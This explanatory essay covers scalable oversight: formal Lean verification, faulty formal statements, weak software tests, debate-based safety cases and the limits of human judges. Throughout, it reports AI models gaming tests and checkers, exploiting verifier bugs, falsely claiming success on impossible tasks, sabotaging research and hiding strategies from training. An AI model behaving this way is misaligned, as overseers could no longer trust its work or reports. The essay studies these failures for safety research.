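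On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without a break, would take more than six months.

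A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. One of the checkers took about 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide for human readers. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions and relies on the Lean code for what it does not prove. Mathematicians therefore had good reason to accept the result before they could follow the argument. Researchers working on scalable oversight hope to make this possible more generally.

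### What people still had to check

The kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement attached to it. A person still has to read that statement, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* puts the necessary reading at about twenty lines. The central one comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In ordinary notation, it states that for every complex number $s$,

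$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\ne 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

Without the condition about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because $\zeta(-2)=0$. The condition $s\ne 1$ is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one, about −0.977. The first version of the formal statement, from the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), lacked this condition until two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis was true.

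People also had to check the axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, because anyone who can add an axiom can prove anything. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why this check matters. Lean had two ways of computing a piece of a text, and they gave different answers when the requested position was extremely large. Together, the two answers implied that an empty text was not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean marked the resulting "proof" as checked, but its list of axioms included an extra one, which was that the compiler's results are correct.

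The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, according to the official account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix within an hour of the formal report. A second checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar wrote a proof that exploited both the kernel's bug and a separate one in nanoda, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). Using several checkers with different bugs protects well against accidental errors, but less well against a proof designed to exploit a bug in each.

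Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a stronger remedy, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. This checker was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being told to. However, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found at least three supposed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed because of a bug outside the kernel. Both observations can be right, since a model trained on accepted proofs can find a bug by chance.

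### A proof of the wrong statement

Once a computer checks the proof, systematic errors can still enter through the statement. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account fall below zero, and someone writes this in Lean:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
    balance - withdrawal ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem looks right and Lean accepts its proof (the short piece after `:=`), but it is true of any software, including software that allows overdrafts. This is because `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so Lean rounds any negative result up to 0. If a customer with $30 withdraws $50, Lean calculates a balance of 0. If the statement used `ℤ`, which includes negative numbers, the balance would be −20, and no valid proof would exist.

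Such mistakes recur because they come from the same few features of the language. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of formal problem statements, classifies 291 corrected errors. In 35% of them, the writer overlooked how Lean represents numbers or operations. For example, one definition required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd. Lean gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, and those beyond its highest power are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so anyone could have proved any claim about "all polynomials with odd coefficients".

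Other mistakes make a statement too strong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. This kind of error wastes effort, but it doesn't mislead anyone into accepting a proof, because none exists.

### How often are formal statements wrong?

Even experts make these mistakes fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing formal versions of the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal. They reviewed every statement in depth, and AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 (22%). In seven other cases, the published theorem itself was false as written, usually because it left out a trivial assumption.

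An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could lead someone to accept a proof of less than the intended claim.

Researchers can mechanically catch some errors in formal statements written by AI models. If a problem has one correct number as its answer and Lean accepts proofs for two different numbers, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports that this test flagged 1.8% of problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.4% of statements by open-weight models. Lean had accepted an answer for only 46% of the open-weight models' statements, so the test flagged about 12% of those. The true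 error rates are probably higher, because the test misses wrong statements that allow only one answer.

A small share of weak statements matters more when the real problems are hard. Suppose that 2% of statements have a trivial proof because of a mistake, and that a system always finds it. If the system can prove a share $p$ of the other statements, the share of its accepted proofs that establish the wrong thing is

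$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98p}$$

The chance that a proved statement is faulty is about 4% if the system can prove half of the non-faulty statements, but 67% if it can prove only 1% of them. So a surprising success on an open problem may well point to a faulty statement. *Formal Conjectures* inspects every such result by hand.

The amount of reading also varies. The Riemann statement relies on definitions that experts had already vetted. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved. This is reasonable evidence, because most mistakes in such a precise statement would make it false, but it would not have helped with the bank account.

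### Software tests as judges

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing shows that the program is right on that input. A program meant to sort any list could pass three tests by storing the three expected answers.

Tests can therefore accept wrong programs, and they can also reject correct ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of accepting wrong programs, in which the AI agent looks for a way to pass, such as finding the official solution online. Both errors are common in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to strengthen the benchmark's tests by generating plausible but wrong solutions and adding tests that reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed (about 20%), according to *Patch correctness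 in automated program repair* (2026).

Some of those 2,184 may have been correct. In a first version, 53 of the 500 problems had new tests that depended on details of the official solution, and the researchers had to revise or remove them. The original tests had this fault too. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

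A test that rejects correct work gives a system in training a reason to cheat. The experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave AI agents a faulty test and instructions not to bypass it. An agent could honestly fail the test, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The automatic check would accept the cheating code.

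Cheating of this kind also happens in ordinary training. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model had learned during training to make programs exit before all the tests had run, which counted as a pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that some newer frontier models recognised that they were in a benchmark and exploited its flaws anyway.

Developers can measure part of the problem by keeping some tests hidden. In *SpecBench* (2026), the visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine the same features as a user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Some of the gap may come from honest failure to make the features work together, but a developer who saw only the visible tests would miss that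 too.

Good tests still take a lot of human judgment. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing possible faults in a benchmark and set aside 73 tasks. When they rewrote a task's instructions, another engineer who had not seen the official solution had to follow them and pass the hidden tests.

### Between a mechanical check and a human verdict

Researchers have tried several ways to make work easier to check when no complete mechanical check exists. One is the prover-verifier game, in which a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker one can verify. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2024 on school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were right, and trained the stronger model to write both correct solutions that the verifier would accept and wrong ones that would fool it.

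People with limited time became better at checking the solutions written in the helpful role but worse at spotting errors in those written to deceive, so the training also produced more convincing wrong answers. The training also needed the correct answers, which limits it to problems somebody can already grade. A later, related method, the debate training of Kenton and colleagues, doesn't need correct answers but relies on the judge's own verdicts.

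Another approach is to check each step of a solution, because a faulty argument can still end in the right number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) trained one reward model on human ratings of individual steps and another on final answers. When choosing among many solutions to a mathematics problem, the model trained on steps picked a correct one 78% of the time and the model trained on final answers 72%. DeepSeek later tried step-level rewards while developing R1 but dropped them, partly because the model learned to exploit them.

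Lean could make such step checks more reliable, but someone has to translate each step first. *FaithSieve* (2026) warns that a translation may replace the original claim with a different one that happens to be provable. In *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system for checking students' proofs, experts found that the AI translator had changed the meaning of 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%), the ones a checker most needs to catch, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%). Often the translator silently corrected the student's mistake because the Lean code would not have compiled otherwise.

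Rubrics break a verdict into a list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer tells the patient when to seek emergency care. A judge, usually an AI model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues reported that training on such scores improved results on a medical benchmark by up to about 30%, compared with training on a single overall rating. But the benchmark also uses rubrics, so it rewards the same kind of answer as the training did. Zenan Huang and colleagues, who also trained a model on rubrics in 2025, found that it began to flatter the user and praise its own answers, and they had to add a rule against this.

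### Questions that resist all of these methods

No mechanical checker can confirm that a specification captures what people want, because their intention exists only in their heads or in ordinary language. They could write a second, more detailed specification to check the first against, but then someone would have to check the second.

A mechanical checker also cannot verify claims about the world. A proof can establish that a drug is safe if certain assumptions about the body hold, but only evidence can show whether they do. A claim that an AI system will never behave harmfully is even harder to check. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include, and a proof would need a formal definition of harm, which no library like Mathlib provides.

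Fuzzy tasks are difficult for a different reason. A computer can run an experiment on a small model and check the statistics, but someone still has to judge whether the result carries over to a much larger one. A rubric for that question would contain the opinions of whoever wrote it.

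## What must be known about human judgment before a scheme can be trusted?

People still have to judge answers that no computer can check. Before developers rely on these judgments to decide that an AI system is safe, they need to know how often people are wrong and on which questions.

### From human judgments to a safe system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, outlines one for a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

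The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for about 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. They train the agent through debate beforehand and continue this training while it works. The argument that this is safe has four steps:

1. Training has brought the debaters to a point where neither could earn much more by changing its strategy.
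2. At that point, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Because training continues, that share stays below a limit, $\varepsilon$, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent that is wrong no more often than $\varepsilon$ can't cause unacceptable harm.

Human judgment enters at step 2. As in Irving's proposal, debate replaces a process that would take too much work to run in full. Here, that process follows every argument and counterargument and puts every final question to a judge. Developers would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process gives mostly correct answers.

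The judge in this process is an AI model that imitates human verdicts, so systematic error must be limited both in people's verdicts and in the model's imitation of them. If people are wrong on at most 2% of final questions and the model departs from them on at most 1%, the simulated judge could be wrong on up to 3%. The model might also misrepresent people's verdicts deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent it judges.

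Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the error rate would need to be. Even a low average may not be enough for step 4. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad, and it needs 30 bad actions to sabotage a paper. If bad actions occur independently, a run contains about ten, and fewer than one run in a million reaches 30. But suppose the bad actions all fall on one research topic where the judge has a blind spot. If that topic comes up in one run out of 20 and 20% of the actions in those runs are bad, the overall rate is still 1%, but each of those runs contains about 200 bad actions.

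Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas in established safety engineering a safety case guides decisions throughout a system's life. Following that practice would mean measuring judges' errors before training begins and again as the debaters change.

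### Measuring a judge against better answers

The simplest test is to hold trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but a judge who does well on these may do worse where nobody can look up the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for an expert to judge and hard for anyone else. For example, a surgeon could grade non-experts' verdicts on an AI system's surgical advice. The non-experts stand in for future experts, who will face systems that know more than they do.

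This method works best on questions that have a clear answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects correct and flawed solutions to difficult questions in several fields, with expert notes on the errors. The experts marked only 222 of the 319 items in its medical set as reliable, meaning that the question and its possible answers were unambiguous. Leaving out the other 97 makes the scores cleaner, but it also removes the ambiguous questions, on which judges may well do worst.

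Finished research can answer some questions that were unclear while it was under way. Bowkis and colleagues propose using projects that ended too recently to be in an AI system's training data. Judges who don't know the outcome could assess the early results, and researchers could compare their verdicts with what happened. The method covers only settled questions, and settling a question can take a long time. Most 19th-century physicists accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905, so an expert grader in 1880 would have wrongly marked down someone who doubted it.

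Developers can also ask a team with more time and expertise to recheck a random sample of verdicts. As Irving's exchange with Wei Dai brought out, this finds only the mistakes that the team doesn't share. Confirming a low error rate also takes a large sample. If the team rechecks $n$ verdicts and finds no mistakes, developers can be 95% confident that the rate of detectable mistakes is below about

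$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Supporting an error-rate limit of 1% would take 300 flawless verdicts, and supporting the limit of one in 2,000 from the earlier five-round debate example would take 6,000. At one verdict per working day, a single team would need about 24 years to collect the larger sample. The sample should also come from the questions that trained debaters ask.

### Planting errors and seeing who finds them

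Researchers who plant an error in a solution know where it is, so they can test whether a judge rejects the solution for the right reason. Some flawed solutions in *FindTheFlaws* contain planted errors, while others contain mistakes that AI models made on their own. Recchia and colleagues used the solutions to test eight AI models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. Each model had to label a solution as correct or flawed and identify what was wrong with any it labeled flawed.

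The table gives the best model's results on several sets. The F1 score measures how well the judge recognised correct work, and the percentages show how often the judge identified the actual error in flawed items.

| Material | F1, best model | Errors identified, best model | Errors identified, human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.937 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Science solutions | 0.799 | 69.1% | Not tested |
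| Mathematics solutions | 0.872 | 87.4% | Not tested |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.970 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for faulty reasons | Not reported | 40.1% | 26.4% |

The human figure for medicine comes from a single clinician, whose F1 score was 0.548. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored about 0.44. A group of clinicians might have done much better, so this score is weak evidence about doctors in general.

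F1 scores and percentages aren't directly comparable, but the models' rankings on the two tasks are. On the science solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct work from flawed work, but worse at identifying the error. A developer who looked only at verdicts would have missed this difference.

The last row matters for debate because the judge's final decision may depend on a single argument. Both people and models often missed faulty reasoning when its conclusion was right, as belief bias would predict. However, human experts disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, so some apparent failures may have been reasonable answers. Another AI model was used to check whether each description of the flaw matched the expert's, which adds another source of error.

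A judge who rejects bad work for the wrong reason may be easy to exploit. Suppose a judge rejects 80 of 100 flawed solutions but identifies the flaw in only 50. The other 30 rejections might depend on something incidental, such as clumsy wording. A system in training could fix the wording and leave the flaw, and the judge would then catch only 50.

Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones. Suppose that reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors and also find 12 real ones. If real errors are equally easy to catch, there were about 15 and the reviewers missed three. But if the real errors come from a system that has learned to get past such reviewers, they might catch only 20% of them. In that case there were about 60, and the reviewers missed 48. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their collection may differ from those of deceptive models or models trained in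 debate.

### Searching for questions that fool the judge

Researchers can search for those errors deliberately. Bowkis and colleagues propose that a red team, which attacks the process, use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers. A second team would then try to find them with AI help. The errors it misses would show which kinds of mistake get past each method of review.

Another kind of search uses debate training. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater, Alice, and continuing to train her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward falls, Bob has found strategies that the earlier training missed. They propose this mainly as a check on exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. *Can we trust the judge?* uses "exploration hacking" differently, for AI systems that manipulate human decisions, and presents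 the same procedure as a way to explore more of the arguments that could mislead a judge.

Developers learn less from a search that fails than from one that finds a particular weakness, which they may be able to fix. Suppose one argument in 100,000 fools the judge. A search that tries 10,000 arguments at random has about a 90% chance of finding none that do, but a training run that tries a million will almost certainly find one. The search therefore has to be at least as thorough as the training it is meant to protect against. Someone also has to know the right answer to tell whether an argument fooled the judge or persuaded it correctly.

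### Why approval may not show that research is right

Several of these methods need a better answer to compare with the judge's. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on aligning advanced AI often has no such answer. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps establish that the next is safe. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective.

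Assessing the safety of an AI system depends on fuzzy tasks, because researchers can't test a dangerous system in a dangerous situation. They study substitutes, such as its behaviour in tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about what the system would do in a real one. If people tend to misjudge this, AI agents trained on their approval will learn to produce research that people approve of, whether or not it is right.

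Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons why an AI agent's errors could be harder to catch. Training concentrates these errors where reviewers don't look, and there may be far more research to review. The agent may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested.

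Scientists usually correct their mistakes through later experiments. With a misaligned system, a mistake might be discovered only after developers have released the system, when it could be too late to correct.

### How five studies can amount to little more than one

The most distinctive part of the argument concerns research in which every individual study is sound. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their new agent is scheming, then run five studies, all of which give reassuring results. Each study gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the agent is not scheming and 30% of the time if it is.

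A reassuring result is three times as likely from a safe agent as from a scheming one. If the five studies are independent, together they multiply the odds of safety by $3^5=243$. The odds start at 4 to 1 and end at 972 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the agent is scheming.

Now suppose that all five studies rely on one assumption, for example that a scheming agent would show certain signs in its internal activity. There is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, and if so, each study reassures 90% of the time even when the agent is scheming. If the assumption is true, a scheming agent passes each study 15% of the time. Each study on its own is exactly as informative as before, because $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.15=0.3$. But the chance that a scheming agent passes all five is

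$$0.2\times0.9^5+0.8\times0.15^5\approx 0.118$$

A safe agent passes all five with probability $0.9^5\approx0.59$, so the five results multiply the odds by only about 5. That leaves a 4.8% chance of scheming, nearly 50 times the figure from the first calculation:

| Evidence | Chance that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| Before any studies | 20% |
| One reassuring study | 7.7% |
| Five, treated as independent | 0.1% |
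| Five that share the assumption | 4.8% |
| A hundred that share the assumption | 4.8% |

More studies of the same kind would help very little, because almost all the remaining risk is that the assumption is false. A reviewer who checked each study separately would find nothing wrong.

Real research would be harder to analyse, since nobody would know the 20% figure and the studies might share several assumptions. They could also share weaknesses because the same model wrote them or the same people reviewed them. According to Bowkis and colleagues, dependencies can exist among a group of papers even when no two are correlated.

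### What can be said in reply

Researchers could respond by looking for evidence that fails in different ways. If a sixth study in the example had the same accuracy but did not rely on the shared assumption, a reassuring result would reduce the chance of scheming from 4.8% to 1.6%. Buhl and colleagues hope to combine their debate argument with other evidence in this way, such as tests of behaviour and studies of a model's internal workings. Bowkis and colleagues point to safety engineering, where analysts use networks of probabilities to map which pieces of evidence depend on one another. But these networks can include only the dependencies that analysts have noticed.

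Researchers can also measure some failures without relying on anyone's opinion. If a coding task is impossible, any claim to have completed it honestly is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Kenton and colleagues knew the answers to their mathematics problems, so they could show that debate training reduced judge hacking. Developers can work on failures like these now, and any improvement may carry over to fuzzy tasks.

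This is a good reason for optimism about the failures themselves, but a weaker reason for optimism about fuzzy research. Researchers would need to evaluate judgments about safety evidence to find out whether honesty on impossible coding tasks carries over to them, and evaluating those judgments is the original problem. They could test this on finished research, where the outcome is known, and a good result would be real evidence that the honesty carries over.

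Another reply is that oversight methods don't need to remove all judgment. Splitting a fuzzy task is useful as long as people judge the parts better than they would judge the whole. Bowkis and colleagues agree, but consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. They also propose testing whether AI agents can correctly combine correlated evidence by having them forecast sets of events that depend on one another. The outcomes later provide ground truth.

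### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, co-authored the safety case and the paper on fuzzy tasks. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by stating beliefs and raising or lowering a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

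*The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky, argues that AI progress will not stop at human level and that developers using anything like current methods would very likely create systems with the wrong goals. It notes that AI systems spent little or no time at the level of top human Go players before far surpassing them. If the same happens with persuasion or research, a judge's error rate against current debaters would be a poor guide to how the judge would do against later ones. A related objection to debate is that a system able to plan ahead might try to win by getting around the debate, for instance by tampering with it. Measurements of how people judge arguments would not cover that risk.

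The strongest argument in Irving's joint papers is that oversight doesn't have to work on an arbitrarily powerful system straight away. Developers could start by overseeing a slightly superhuman system, in a setting where a few mistakes do little damage, and have it help find better oversight methods for its successors. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that people are less likely to miss more serious errors, so that those they missed would be mostly harmless.

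Researchers can test whether people catch serious errors more reliably than less serious ones. If they do, a moderate error rate may be tolerable. But training could reverse this pattern if it most rewards errors that are both serious and hidden. The plan to proceed in stages also relies on assessing each stage correctly, and Irving's paper with Bowkis explains how such assessments could go wrong without anyone noticing. Irving therefore accepts much of the worry about systematic error, and the disagreement seems to be more about whether researchers can learn to limit it in time.

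Paul Christiano, who proposed debate with Irving in 2018, appears to fall somewhere between them. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

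One of the more relevant experiments for this dispute in AISI's cognitive science agenda would test how small disturbances affect oversight protocols with human judges. Debate protocols for breaking up long arguments rely on small errors having small effects, and AISI knew of no earlier work that tested this with human participants. Researchers could alter a few of the judges' answers and count how often the outcome changes. To learn about systematic error, they should alter groups of answers on the same topic as well as answers chosen at random.

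AISI also wants people to try out prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to withstand arguments whose flaw nobody can find. Irving has written that scalable oversight experiments since the original work on that problem had too little statistical power to detect it reliably. Their failure to find such arguments is therefore weak evidence that debate is safe from them. A useful trial would include long arguments with flaws that the debaters struggle to locate, and enough participants to measure how often those arguments win.

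Another proposal is to replicate a human experiment on cross-examination. Cross-examination is meant to stop debaters from winning through ambiguous language. A debater might, for instance, use "safe" in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part can't notice the change. The method involves questioning a saved copy of a debater from earlier in the debate. Human trials can only approximate this, because nobody can restore a person to an earlier state of mind.

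To weight verdicts by confidence, as AISI proposes, developers could give less weight to a judge's hesitant answers or to judges whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. Either method would help only if people are less confident on questions they systematically get wrong, and they were not less confident on illusory inferences. An experiment should therefore report confidence separately for questions that mislead most people.

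The agenda also includes the question of how long judges should spend on each item. Extra time reduces the number of verdicts available for training, and it may be wasted on questions that are very easy or hopelessly hard. Researchers could give judges different amounts of time on the same items and see which errors disappear. A limit on systematic error would have to cover the errors that remain however long judges take.
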